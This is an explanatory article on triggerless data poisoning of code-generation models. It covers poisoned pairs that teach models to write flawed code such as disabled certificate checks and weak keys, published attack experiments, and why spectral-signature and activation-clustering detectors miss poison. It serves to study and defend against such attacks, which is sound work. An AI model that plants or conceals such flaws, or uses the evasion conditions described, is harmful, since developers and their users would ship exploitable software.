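# Detecting triggerless data poisoning in code-generation language models

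## What triggerless poisoning of a code generator is

A code generator is a machine-learning model that writes code from a description in ordinary language or continues code that a programmer has begun. Products such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor use such models. The models learn from very large collections of existing code, much of it from public websites. This exposes them to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. In triggerless poisoning, the planted examples pair ordinary programming requests with code that works but contains a security flaw. A model trained on them tends to write the flawed code when a programmer makes a similar request. The request does not need to contain a secret phrase or odd marker, so anyone cleaning the training data has no marker to search for.

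### Learning from pairs of description and code

Developers usually build a code generator in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from millions of lines of code and text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller dataset for one task, such as turning English descriptions into Python. Each item in that dataset is a pair (x, y), where x is the description and y is code that does what x describes.

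Most of the models in research on this attack have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the description as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. These vectors are the model's representation of the description. The decoder then produces the code one token at a time. At each step it uses the encoder's vectors and the code so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the loss

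L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives high probability to the code that the dataset pairs with the description. Nothing in this sum refers to security. If y contains a flaw, training raises the probability of the flaw along with everything else in y. The same holds for models without a separate encoder, such as GPT-2, one of the two kinds of model that Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked in *You Autocomplete Me*. GPT-2 predicts each token from all the tokens before it.

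In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) set out the triggerless attack on models that turn descriptions into code. They point out that developers often download ready-made datasets or gather code from GitHub, Hugging Face and Stack Overflow, because writing and checking thousands of pairs by hand is slow. Anyone can publish on these sites. Dataset builders often select repositories by popularity, which is easy to fake. Schuster and colleagues found that about 600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, were enough to put a repository among the 5,000 most popular in Python, and that several online services claimed to sell stars.

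The attacker also doesn't need much data. *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports on a study by the AI company Anthropic in which a few hundred documents were enough to poison even the biggest models. Fine-tuning datasets can be as small as a thousand samples, and poisoning them takes even fewer. Cotroneo and colleagues planted 20 poisoned samples, 2.9% of their data, and one model then wrote vulnerable code for up to 41% of the targeted prompts.

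### The clean pair and the poisoned pair

Let y_c be secure code that implements the description x. The clean pair is (x, y_c), and the poisoned pair is (x, y_p), where y_p is vulnerable code that has the same functionality. y_c is called the secure counterpart of the poisoned sample.

Cotroneo and colleagues illustrate this with a request for Python code that creates an SSL context, an object that holds the settings for an encrypted internet connection. The secure code creates a default context, then turns on checks that the server's certificate is valid and that it belongs to the host the program meant to reach. The poisoned version differs in two tokens. `True` becomes `False`, which turns off the host-name check, and `CERT_REQUIRED` becomes `CERT_NONE`, which makes the program accept a connection without a valid certificate. This weakness is listed as CWE-295, Improper Certificate Validation,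 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. It lets an attacker who sits between the program and the server pose as the server by presenting a false certificate.

Cotroneo and colleagues call y_c and y_p "semantically equivalent", and so does Improta (2025) in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, a follow-up that tested ways of finding the poison. Here the phrase means only that the two programs agree on ordinary inputs. In the strict sense, two programs P and Q are equivalent if P(i) = Q(i) for every possible input i. Renaming a variable leaves a program equivalent in this sense, and Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code*, give it as their example of a change that preserves semantics. The two SSL programs fail the strict test. When the server is honest, both connect, encrypt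 the traffic and exchange the same data. When the certificate is false, the secure program refuses the connection and the poisoned one accepts it, which is the vulnerability the poison is meant to introduce.

Other pairs in the same research have this structure. Python's `smtplib.SMTP_SSL()` and `smtplib.SMTP()` can both deliver an email, but the second sends it unencrypted over the network (CWE-319). A 1,024-bit encryption key works as well for its owner as a 2,048-bit key but is easier to break (CWE-326). A program using the weaker key may appear to behave normally even during an attack, because the eavesdropper works on a copy of the traffic.

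Ordinary software tests therefore give little protection. A test suite for the SSL code would typically connect to a working server and check the reply, and y_p would pass. A test with a false certificate would expose the flaw, but someone has to think of writing it, and most training samples are fragments that can't run on their own. Surface features such as length aren't reliable signs either. In the dataset of Cotroneo and colleagues, safe snippets were longer on average (31 tokens against 24) because safe code often contains checks that unsafe code lacks. In Improta's enlarged version, unsafe snippets were longer (50 tokens against 44).

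### Backdoors, indiscriminate poisoning and a borderline case

Most earlier work on poisoned code models concerns backdoor attacks, in which the attacker adds a trigger t, such as a rare word or a line of dead code, to the input of each poisoned sample and pairs the altered input with the bad output. The model learns to misbehave when t is present and to behave normally otherwise. To use the backdoor, someone must get t into the prompt. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) lists access to the training data and to the model's later inputs among the requirements of a backdoor. Triggerless poisoning does not require access to later inputs, because the model can produce the bad output when a programmer makes an ordinary request, such as one for an SSL context.

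Both attacks are selective: the attacker wants bad output on some prompts and normal output on the rest. Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to make the model worse at everything. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) describes it as an attack on availability, since legitimate users end up with a system they can't rely on. A recent example is Poison Fountain, a project Futurism covered in January 2026. It gives website owners hidden links to put in their pages, which lead the crawlers that collect AI training data to code full of logic errors. A developer has some chance of noticing such damage, because the model's general performance drops. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) calls the harm on the inputs the attacker cares about "target damage" and the harm on all others "collateral damage". An attacker who uses triggerless poisoning on a code generator wants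 high target damage with almost no collateral damage.

Triggerless attacks on code generators target a whole family of requests, such as every description that asks for an SSL context. The term "triggerless" is used more narrowly in image recognition, where, according to *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), such attacks usually aim at one particular image.

Whether this counts as triggerless depends on how "trigger" is defined, because the subject of the request could itself be called one. Hussain and colleagues define a trigger broadly enough to include something already present in the input, in which case the attacker only needs to change the output. Schuster and colleagues use the word in a similar way. In one of their attacks, the model suggests ECB, an insecure encryption mode, wherever a programmer has to choose a mode. They call the surrounding code the "trigger" even though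 the attacker cannot change what programmers type.

For detection, it is more useful to ask what a poisoned sample contains that a clean sample on the same subject lacks. In the SSL example, that is only the flaw. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It defines a poisoning attack as one that takes effect in any harmless context on the relevant task, and a backdoor as one that also requires a trigger. By this standard, the ECB attack is triggerless when it affects all programmers.

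Some attacks are closer to backdoors, even though the attacker never alters a prompt. Schuster and colleagues also built a version that works only in files from a chosen company or developer, which the model recognises by features such as a copyright notice. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer's formatting style, which automatic formatters impose on many projects, as the condition for writing vulnerable code. In both cases the poisoned samples share a feature besides the flaw, so a detector can look for that feature too.

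### What the attacker and the defender can reach

Cotroneo and colleagues, and also Improta, assume an attacker who can change only a small part of the training data. This attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or settings, doesn't control training, and never sees or edits the prompts that programmers write later. A victim collects the poisoned data along with much more clean data, fine-tunes a model on it and puts the model to use. The attack counts as successful only if the generated code works and contains the flaw, since a programmer would probably throw away code that doesn't work.

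In their SSL illustration, Cotroneo and colleagues imagine an attacker who poisons all the correct samples that create an SSL context. This assumes more control than someone who only publishes new repositories has, since other people's secure examples stay in the dataset and presumably pull the model back towards y_c. The poisoning rate ε is the share of all training samples that are poisoned, so it doesn't measure the poisoned share on a particular subject. Twenty poisoned samples could be most of what a model sees on one subject or a small minority of it.

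Tran and colleagues assume a more powerful attacker, who fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. People who download the model may never see the data it was trained on.

A defender can look for poison in the training data, in a model's representations of that data, or in the finished model's output. The most direct approach is to search the data before training, using static analysis to find known insecure patterns without running the code. The defender can also train a model on the suspect data and examine its representations, in the hope that the vectors for poisoned samples differ from those for clean ones. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both developed against backdoors, work this way. Both approaches can flag individual samples, which the defender can then remove. Yan and colleagues assume a defender who can only send prompts to the finished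 model and read the answers, as a customer of an online service can. These answers may show that the model tends to produce a certain vulnerability, but they don't identify the training samples responsible.

### Measuring a detector

A detector that examines samples flags some as poisoned, and its quality depends on four counts. The table gives these counts for a test in which Improta ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on 1,200 training samples, 5% of them poisoned. The number of clean samples that Semgrep did not flag is 1,200 minus the other three counts.

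| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Clean | 80 | 1,060 | 1,140 |
| Total | 115 | 1,085 | 1,200 |

Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, here 35/115, or 30%. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags, here 35/60, or 58%. A detector can raise either figure at the expense of the other. For instance, flagging every sample gives a recall of 100% but a precision of 5%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low and is 0.40 here.

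Two measures of false alarms have similar names but very different values. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that the detector flags, here 80/1,140, or 7%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged samples that are clean, here 80/115, or 70%, and always equals one minus the precision. Some papers call the false discovery rate the "false positive rate", so readers have to check the denominator.

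Accuracy, the share of all samples that the detector classifies correctly, is (35 + 1,060)/1,200, or 91%. A detector that never flags anything would score 95%, because it is right about all 1,140 clean samples, even though it finds no poison. In general, such a detector's accuracy is 1 − ε, so its accuracy rises as poison gets rarer. Improta therefore judges the methods mainly by precision, recall and F1 on the poisoned samples.

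Rare poison also lowers precision, even for a detector that works exactly as well as before. With recall R and false positive rate F,

precision = εR / (εR + (1 − ε)F).

If R and F keep their values from the table while the poisoning rate falls from 5% to 1%, precision falls from 30% to about 8%. In a dataset of 100,000 samples, the detector would flag roughly 7,500, including about 580 poisoned ones, and miss more than 400 other poisoned samples. At a rate of 0.1%, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If the dataset contains no poison, recall is undefined because there is nothing to find, which leaves only the false positive rate, the share of good data the detector would throw away.

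## Experiments on how well the attack works

A detector is more useful the more harm the poison does. Cotroneo and colleagues measured this harm in 72 experiments. They trained three models on data with different kinds and amounts of poison, gave each trained model requests that could elicit the planted flaw, and read the answers.

### The dataset and the models

Cotroneo and colleagues first had to build a suitable dataset, which they called PoisonPy. They adapted two existing collections for testing the security of generated code. SecurityEval contains Python samples covering 75 types of weakness, and LLMSecEval contains descriptions and secure implementations for 83 Python programs. To prepare the samples for training, they cut them into short snippets, separated the vulnerable lines from the safe ones and filled out the descriptions where necessary.

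PoisonPy has 823 descriptions, averaging ten tokens each. Of these, 568 have only secure code. The other 255 have both a vulnerable snippet and a secure version, which the researchers wrote by applying MITRE's recommended fix for the weakness. They could therefore start with entirely secure training data and add poison in measured steps.

The vulnerable snippets cover 24 CWEs, half of which are among MITRE's 40 most dangerous. Cotroneo and colleagues sorted them into three groups. Taint propagation (109 samples) covers programs that pass unchecked user input to a sensitive function, as in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form. Insecure configuration (73 samples) includes the SSL example. Data protection (73 samples) includes weak encryption keys and unencrypted email.

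Seq2Seq, the oldest design of the three models, is a recurrent network that reads a description word by word. The researchers trained it from scratch on PoisonPy. They added a decoder to CodeBERT, an encoder pre-trained on millions of lines of code in six programming languages. CodeT5+ is a pre-trained encoder and decoder with 220 million weights.

Each experiment combined one model, one vulnerability group and one dose of poison. The doses ranged from 5 to 40 poisoned samples in steps of five, or 0.7% to 5.8% of the roughly 690 training samples. Three models, three groups and eight doses gave 72 combinations, each run once.

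The test set had 100 descriptions, 34 for taint propagation and 33 for each of the other groups. Cotroneo and colleagues chose them because each could lead a poisoned model to write flawed code. They judged the output by hand, since tools such as CodeQL and Bandit need complete programs and the models mostly wrote fragments. Several of them judged the snippets independently and then settled the few disagreements.

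The attack success rate was the share of the 33 or 34 prompts in the poisoned group for which the model wrote code with a weakness from that group. The researchers' definition of a successful attack also requires the code to be correct, but the rate doesn't measure correctness. They estimated that separately by comparing the output with reference code, so some snippets counted as successes may not have worked.

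### How often the models wrote vulnerable code

All the models wrote some vulnerable code after training with 20 poisoned samples (2.9% of the training data), and none did without poisoning. Cotroneo and colleagues give percentages, so the counts below are calculated from those percentages and the number of prompts in each group.

| Model | Taint propagation | Insecure configuration | Data protection |
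|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeT5+ | 14 of 34 (41%) | 12 of 33 (36%) | 11 of 33 (33%) |
| CodeBERT | 4 of 34 (12%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 11 of 33 (33%) |
| Seq2Seq | 3 of 34 (9%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |

Samples this small give imprecise estimates. For 14 successes in 34, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 58%. That interval accounts only for the choice of prompts, and a second training run on the same data might also have given a different count.

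In the two pre-trained models, CodeT5+ and CodeBERT, the attack's success rate rose by about 5.3 percentage points for every five extra poisoned samples. The highest of the 72 results was about 81%, with less than 6% of the data poisoned. The average over all doses and groups was 37.4% for CodeT5+, 24.2% for CodeBERT and 9.9% for Seq2Seq. If the rise was steady, the pre-trained models averaged roughly 50% at the highest dose.

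The 0% baseline also may not hold in practice, because the unpoisoned models were fine-tuned only on secure snippets, whereas real training data contains ordinary mistakes. Tran and colleagues found that, even before their attack, a model from the Qwen2.5-Coder family wrote vulnerable code in 3.4% of cases in a test for improper input validation and 10.4% in a test for SQL injection. In such a model, the effect of poisoning is the increase over the existing rate, and a single vulnerable answer is not evidence of an attack.

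### What drives success

To compare the influence of model, dose and vulnerability group, Cotroneo and colleagues split up the variation in the 72 success rates. The total variation is the sum of the squared differences between each rate and the overall average. The part due to the model is

SS(model) = 24 × Σₘ (S̄ₘ − S̄)²,

where S̄ₘ is the average success rate of model m, S̄ is the overall average and 24 is the number of experiments per model. The parts due to dose and group have the same form. Whatever remains belongs to interactions, for example when extra poison affects one model more than another.

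The dose accounted for 37.3% of the variation in success, the model for 35.0% and the vulnerability group for 3.8%. The largest interaction, between model and dose, accounted for 9.9%.

These shares depend on what the researchers chose to compare. Much of the 35% share for model comes from including Seq2Seq, which was poor at the task even without poison. Comparing three similar pre-trained models would probably give a smaller share, and a narrower range of doses would reduce the share for dose. Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that models which write better code are also easier to poison, and found a moderate correlation (r = 0.44) between code quality and attack success. However, CodeT5+ and CodeBERT had nearly the same quality scores but quite different success rates, so quality can't be the whole explanation.

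They also conclude that the group of vulnerabilities doesn't influence success. Their averages make this doubtful: 28.5% for data protection, 24.1% for insecure configuration and 18.9% for taint propagation. A factor can have a real effect and still explain little of the total variation if other factors have much larger effects. Each combination ran only once, so the experiments don't directly measure chance variation, but the three-way interaction can serve as a rough substitute. Measured against it, and allowing for the number of categories in each factor, the variation between groups is about nine times what would be expected from chance alone.

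Cotroneo and colleagues attribute the lower rate for taint propagation to its longer snippets, which are harder for a model to reproduce. The group sizes suggest another possible reason. If the test prompts came from the 255 descriptions with two versions, each of the smaller groups had 40 such descriptions left for training (73 minus 33). The largest number of poisoned samples the researchers used was also 40, a limit they attribute to a shortage of vulnerable samples. With 40 poisoned samples, every remaining description in those two groups would have had its secure code replaced. Taint propagation would have had 75 left (109 minus 34), so 35 would have kept their secure code, which could teach the model the safe version. The results at 20 samples don't settle the matter, since CodeT5+ did worst on the other two groups and CodeBERT did worst on taint propagation.

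A poisoning rate of 5.8% may therefore have meant replacing every secure example of the targeted weakness that had a vulnerable version. An attacker who can only add samples could succeed considerably less often at the same poisoning rate.

### The stealth test

Cotroneo and colleagues also asked whether the attack would reduce code quality enough for a developer to notice. They compared each generated snippet with a reference implementation using edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other. They scaled it so that higher scores mean greater similarity and 100% is an exact match. Earlier work had found that edit distance was among the measures that agree best with human judgements of whether security-related Python code is correct.

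For each model, the researchers used a one-sample t-test to check whether the average score after poisoning, over all groups and doses, differed from the score without poison. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if poisoning had no effect on the average. They treated p-values below 0.05 as significant.

| Model | Score before | Average score after | p-value |
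|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeBERT | 45.96% | 46.55% | 0.108 |
| CodeT5+ | 48.23% | 47.62% | 0.103 |
| Seq2Seq | 26.83% | 29.70% | < 0.0001 |

From the first two rows, Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that the attack is undetectable in pre-trained models. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't establish that there is no difference, only that the test failed to find one. Here the figures do at least limit its size. They imply 95% confidence intervals of about −0.1 to 1.3 points for CodeBERT and −1.4 to 0.1 points for CodeT5+, so a large change in average similarity is unlikely. (The test treats the score before poisoning as exact, though another training run would probably have given a slightly different one.)

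The weaker step is inferring from a small change in similarity that nobody can detect the attack. Edit distance hardly responds to the flaws in question, so we would expect a stable score even when the attack succeeds. For example, shortening an encryption key from 2,048 to 1,024 bits changes three characters. If the reference code is secure, a typical snippet is 100 characters long, and poison causes a change of this size on 14 of the 100 prompts, the average score falls by about 0.4 points, which is well within the margins above.

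Checking the generated code for vulnerabilities, however, does reveal the attack. Cotroneo and colleagues read CodeT5+'s answers to 34 suitable requests and found that the number of vulnerable snippets rose from zero to 14. The attack was plainly visible to anyone who knew, as they did, which weaknesses to look for and which requests to make, but a developer usually doesn't know this. Their test therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a developer who monitors only average similarity to reference code will probably miss the poison.

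Even that conclusion applies only to security-sensitive subjects, which all 100 prompts came from. The experiments don't show whether poisoning affects ordinary programming tasks such as sorting a list. The stealth test also doesn't examine the training samples. Poisoned samples could stand out clearly in a model's representations, or match a known insecure pattern, even if average output quality stays the same.

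Seq2Seq's score, unusually, went up. Cotroneo and colleagues explain that the vulnerable snippets were shorter on average, which made them easier for a weak model to learn. They count the increase as a failure of stealth because the output changed measurably, but a developer checking for damage might well see the higher score as an improvement.

### How far the results reach

The experiments show that replacing a few dozen samples can change what a small model writes, but they are less useful for predicting the effect on a commercial coding assistant. PoisonPy's training set is tiny, and its snippets average around 30 tokens, while programmers routinely ask for whole functions or files. The test prompts closely match the poisoned subjects, so the success rates apply to requests near the attacker's target rather than a typical user's requests. The models tested include CodeBERT, from 2020,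 and CodeT5+, from 2023.

Improta later enlarged the dataset to 1,610 pairs and poisoned CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and another small model, AST-T5, at rates from 5% to 20%. Improta measured similarity to reference code and the performance of detectors, but didn't count how often the models wrote the planted flaws, so this work doesn't replicate the success rates. Similarity again changed very little with the amount of poison. CodeT5+ scored about 48% on edit distance in both studies, but CodeBERT fell from 46% to 10%, which shows how much results can depend on the dataset.

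In 2026, Yan and colleagues re-implemented four published attacks on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 to test a scanner for poisoned models. They used versions with about seven billion weights, more than 30 times as many as CodeT5+. Schuster and colleagues developed one of the four attacks, and the others differ from it mainly in how they disguise the planted code. Yan and colleagues built each attack with and without a trigger, at poisoning rates between 1% and 5%. The triggerless versions covered three weaknesses and produced 14 poisoned models per architecture, for a total of 42.

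In these experiments, the model had to continue a partly written program, so the surrounding code replaced the English description. To see how the attack's success depends on the amount of poison, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama on 80,000 examples, using the triggerless version of Schuster and colleagues' attack and varying the poisoning rate from 0.175% to 4.2%. The planted flaw allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. The researchers tested the model on 20 ordinary prompts and checked whether the flaw appeared in the first answer, the first three or the first five.

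Success was low at the lower poisoning rates and rose at higher ones, the same general pattern as in PoisonPy. But even the lowest rate meant 140 poisoned samples, more than three times the maximum in PoisonPy, and the highest meant 3,360. The result confirms that triggerless poisoning can work on a model of this size, but it doesn't test the finding that 20 samples are enough. The experiment used only 20 prompts and one model, so its success rates are imprecise.

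It remains uncertain whether size itself makes a model easier to poison. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) mentions work from 2024 in which the largest language models were the most susceptible. The ranking of Cotroneo and colleagues' three models is consistent with this, but those models also differ in design and pre-training.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a related attack that had a high success rate on a model with seven billion weights. Some companies use people's feedback on a chatbot's answers to train it further, and the attack poisons this feedback. The attacker can't insert code into the training data directly, but gets the model to produce an insecure answer and then marks that answer as good, so training makes similar answers more likely.

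The planted flaw was `verify=False`, a setting that makes a Python program skip the certificate check when it contacts a website, which is the same weakness as in the SSL example. Hillel and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 examples of feedback, 10% of them poisoned. The model then used the insecure setting in 60% of its answers when asked to write code for ordinary tasks, such as fetching data from a financial service. When it had to choose between a secure and an insecure version, it chose the insecure one 53% of the time. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

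These figures aren't directly comparable with those from PoisonPy because this experiment used a higher poisoning rate, a single flaw, and a different training method. However, the test requests contained no trigger, and the model still wrote the vulnerable code more than half the time.

Hillel and colleagues also tried to plant invented facts and false financial news. At the same dose, these attacks worked on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model answered freely. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behavior a model already has than to teach it a new one. Extensive pre-training on public code probably includes many examples of `verify=False`, so the poison only has to make the model write it more often. This could also explain why Cotroneo and colleagues found the pre-trained models much easier to poison than the one they trained from scratch.

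## How spectral signatures and activation clustering work, and what they assume

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both look for a small group of samples whose representations in a trained model lie apart from the rest. Both methods were developed in 2018 for classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list. Their success depends mainly on how far the poisoned samples' representations lie from the clean ones and how much the clean ones vary.

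### The spectral signature algorithm

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed their method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In a typical attack, they took pictures of planes, added a coloured pixel as the trigger, labelled them "bird" and put them in the training set. A defender who doesn't know which pictures these are proceeds as follows:

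1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the samples with one label and record the representation R(x) of each, usually from one of the model's later layers.
3. Compute the mean of these vectors, R̂, and subtract it from each of them.
4. Find v, the direction along which the centred vectors vary most. If they form the rows of a matrix M, then v is the top right singular vector of M, which is also the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
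5. Score each sample by s(x) = ((R(x) − R̂)·v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores, up to a share of 1.5ε, where ε is the defender's upper estimate of the poisoning rate.
7. Repeat this for every other label, then train a new model on the remaining data.

Step 6 always causes some false alarms. If 60 of 1,200 samples with the same label are poisoned and the defender's estimate is correct, the algorithm removes 90 samples, so its precision can't exceed 67%. It also removes samples from labels that contain no poison. Hussain and colleagues describe a general version that removes βεN of N samples, where β is the "removal ratio". Their "detection success rate" is the precision, meaning the share of removed samples that are poisoned, and it can't exceed 1/β when β is above 1.

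Tran, Li and Mądry also worked out when the algorithm should succeed. They call the clean and poisoned vectors ε-spectrally separable if there is a threshold t such that

Pr[ |(R(x) − μ)·v| > t ] < ε for clean samples, and

Pr[ |(R(x) − μ)·v| < t ] < ε for poisoned samples,

where μ is the mean of all the vectors together. In other words, hardly any clean samples lie far out along v and hardly any poisoned ones lie close in. Let Δ be the difference between the clean mean and the poisoned mean, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The researchers proved that the groups are separable if

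‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, this condition requires a gap of about 11 standard deviations, and at 1%, about 24.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers describe its constants as somewhat arbitrary.

The researchers' image classifiers showed the pattern the method needs. Singular values measure how much the vectors spread along each direction, and for clean pictures of birds the three largest were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. Adding the poisoned planes raised them to 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130, so one direction now stood out. The method did not work on the raw pixels. Their explanation is that the trigger alone is strong evidence for the label "bird", so training amplifies it in the later layers until it outweighs the ordinary differences between birds.

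### When the poison determines the top direction

The proof rests on a formula that shows what happens when the amplification is weaker. If Σ_C is the covariance matrix of the clean vectors and Σ_P that of the poisoned ones, the covariance of the mixture is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_C + εΣ_P + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms are the average spread inside the groups. The last term is the extra spread from the gap between them, and it acts only along Δ. Since v is the direction of greatest total spread, it points towards the poison only if this extra spread is large enough.

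Suppose that both groups have the same covariance, with variance 1 along Δ and variance 10 along the strongest ordinary direction, at right angles to Δ. The ordinary direction might reflect the difference between short and long descriptions, for example. If the gap has length g, the total variance along Δ is 1 + ε(1 − ε)g². It exceeds 10 only if

g > √(9 / (ε(1 − ε))).

The gap must therefore be more than 7.5 standard deviations at a poisoning rate of 20%, 13.8 at 5% and about 30 at 1%.

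Gaps this large make the poisoned samples almost perfectly separable from the clean ones, but the algorithm can still miss them. With a gap of 10, a poisoning rate of 5% and normally distributed vectors, a cut halfway between the two means would misclassify fewer than one sample in a million. But the variance along Δ is only 5.75, so v is the ordinary direction, along which the poisoned samples look like all the others. Removing the 7.5% of samples with the highest scores therefore catches about 7.5% of the poisoned samples, no more than removing samples at random would.

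Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, partly solved this problem by using several directions at once. If V contains the top k singular vectors v₁, …, v_k as its rows, their score is

s(x) = ‖(R(x) − R̂)Vᵀ‖₂,

the length of the sample's deviation from the mean within those k directions. They reasoned that a trigger made of dead code changes the structure of a program and may show up in many dimensions, whereas the image experiments used single pixels and tiny shapes. In the example above, the poison direction ranks second if all the other ordinary variances are below 5.75, so k = 2 would be enough to include it.

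The poison direction now only has to be among the top k, but each extra direction also adds ordinary variation to the score. This may be why larger values of k didn't steadily improve the results. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi settled on k = 10, which worked well on most of their triggers.

They also had to choose a vector to represent each program. Counts of the words in the code did not separate poisoned samples from clean ones at all, nor did the vectors the model assigns to single tokens before processing them together. The encoder's output worked better, as did context vectors, the weighted combinations of encoder vectors that the decoder uses as it writes each token. A sample has one context vector for every output token, so they used the highest score among them. Whether the encoder's output or the context vectors worked better depended on the model.

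### How activation clustering works

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a model can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. In the paper's example, a backdoored model recognizes an ordinary speed-limit sign by its usual features but classifies a stop sign as a speed limit because of a sticker. This difference should be visible in the activations, the numbers that the model's artificial neurons produce for each input.

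The defender trains a model on the suspect data, runs every training sample through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. The defender then groups the samples by label and handles each group separately. These activation vectors are often very long, and distances become less informative in high dimensions, so the defender compresses them. Chen and colleagues reduced each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for combinations of activations that are statistically independent of one another. Finally, the defender divides each label's compressed vectors into two clusters and decides whether one of them is poison.

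Improta tested other tools for dimensionality reduction and clustering when adapting the method to code generation. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions with the most variance. t-SNE produces a low-dimensional map designed to keep similar samples close together. K-means assigns each sample to the nearest of k centres (here k = 2), moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Agglomerative clustering starts with every sample as its own group and repeatedly merges the closest two groups until only two remain.

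All of these produce two clusters whether or not there is any poison. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed three rules for judging them:

- **Reclassification:** Train a new model without the suspect cluster and let it label the samples in that cluster. If it mostly gives them one particular other label, such as "stop sign", they are probably poisoned.
- **Relative size:** Treat a cluster as poison if it is smaller than the largest share the attacker could plausibly have poisoned. Clean labels usually split nearly in half, and at worst 70 to 30.
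- **Silhouette score:** Measure how well two clusters fit the data, and suspect the smaller cluster if the score is high. The researchers suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but two of their ten poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10, while clean ones scored up to 0.11.

The activation clustering paper reports that reclassification was the most reliable way to identify a poisoned cluster. Reclassification depends on a poisoned sample having a true label that differs from the one in the dataset. A triggerless poisoned sample in a code generator has no such label, because its target output, y_p, is a working answer to the request. Relative size and the silhouette score can still be computed, but they are only meaningful if the clustering has isolated the poison.

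### When two clusters isolate the poison

k-means tries to make each cluster as compact as possible. Total variance is the variance inside the clusters plus the variance between their centres, so the most compact split is also the one with the most variance between centres. If a split puts a share p of the samples in one cluster and the centres are a distance m apart, the variance between them is p(1 − p)m².

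A split into poisoned and clean samples therefore gives ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². The main alternative is to cut all the samples in half across the strongest ordinary direction. If the variance in that direction is λ and the distribution is normal, the average of each half lies √(2λ/π) from the overall mean. The centres are twice that distance apart and p is one half, so the variance between them is

¼ × (2√(2λ/π))² = (2/π)λ.

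Two-means can be expected to isolate the poison only if

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > (2/π)λ, or roughly 0.64λ.

This is an approximation, since the best split may run at an angle between the two, and k-means doesn't always find it. With λ = 10 as before, the gap has to exceed about 6.3 at a poisoning rate of 20%, 11.6 at 5% and 25.4 at 1%. These thresholds are slightly lower than the spectral method's, but they rise just as steeply when the poison becomes rarer.

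When the gap is too small, the clusters split the clean samples roughly in half, and each half contains its share of the poison. This is worse than finding nothing, because a defender who discards the slightly smaller cluster would lose almost half the clean data. If 5% of all samples are poisoned, only about 5% of the discarded ones would be.

How the inequality applies depends on the compression method. PCA leaves the variances as they are, so the inequality applies directly, and PCA may discard the poison direction before clustering. Independent component analysis (ICA) usually starts by rescaling the data so that every direction it keeps has the same variance. The strongest ordinary direction then no longer has more variance than the others, which may be why Chen and colleagues got better results with ICA than with PCA. t-SNE doesn't preserve variances or large distances, so the inequality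 is of little use for predicting clusters on a t-SNE map.

### What changes without class labels

In their original form, both methods compare each picture only with others that have the same label, such as "bird". Training a classifier tends to give these pictures similar representations, since they all require the same output. This keeps the ordinary variance within a label small, which makes poisoned pictures easier to find.

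A code generator has no fixed list of labels, because nearly every description needs different code. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore dropped the loop over labels and applied the spectral method to the whole dataset. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) does the same with activation clustering. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) keeps the loop in its description of the spectral algorithm, but looping over labels is only possible when the outputs fall into classes.

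Pooling adds a new source of variance. If a share wⱼ of the samples belongs to programming task j, with mean μⱼ and covariance Σⱼ, and μ is the overall mean, the pooled covariance is

Σⱼ wⱼΣⱼ + Σⱼ wⱼ(μⱼ − μ)(μⱼ − μ)ᵀ,

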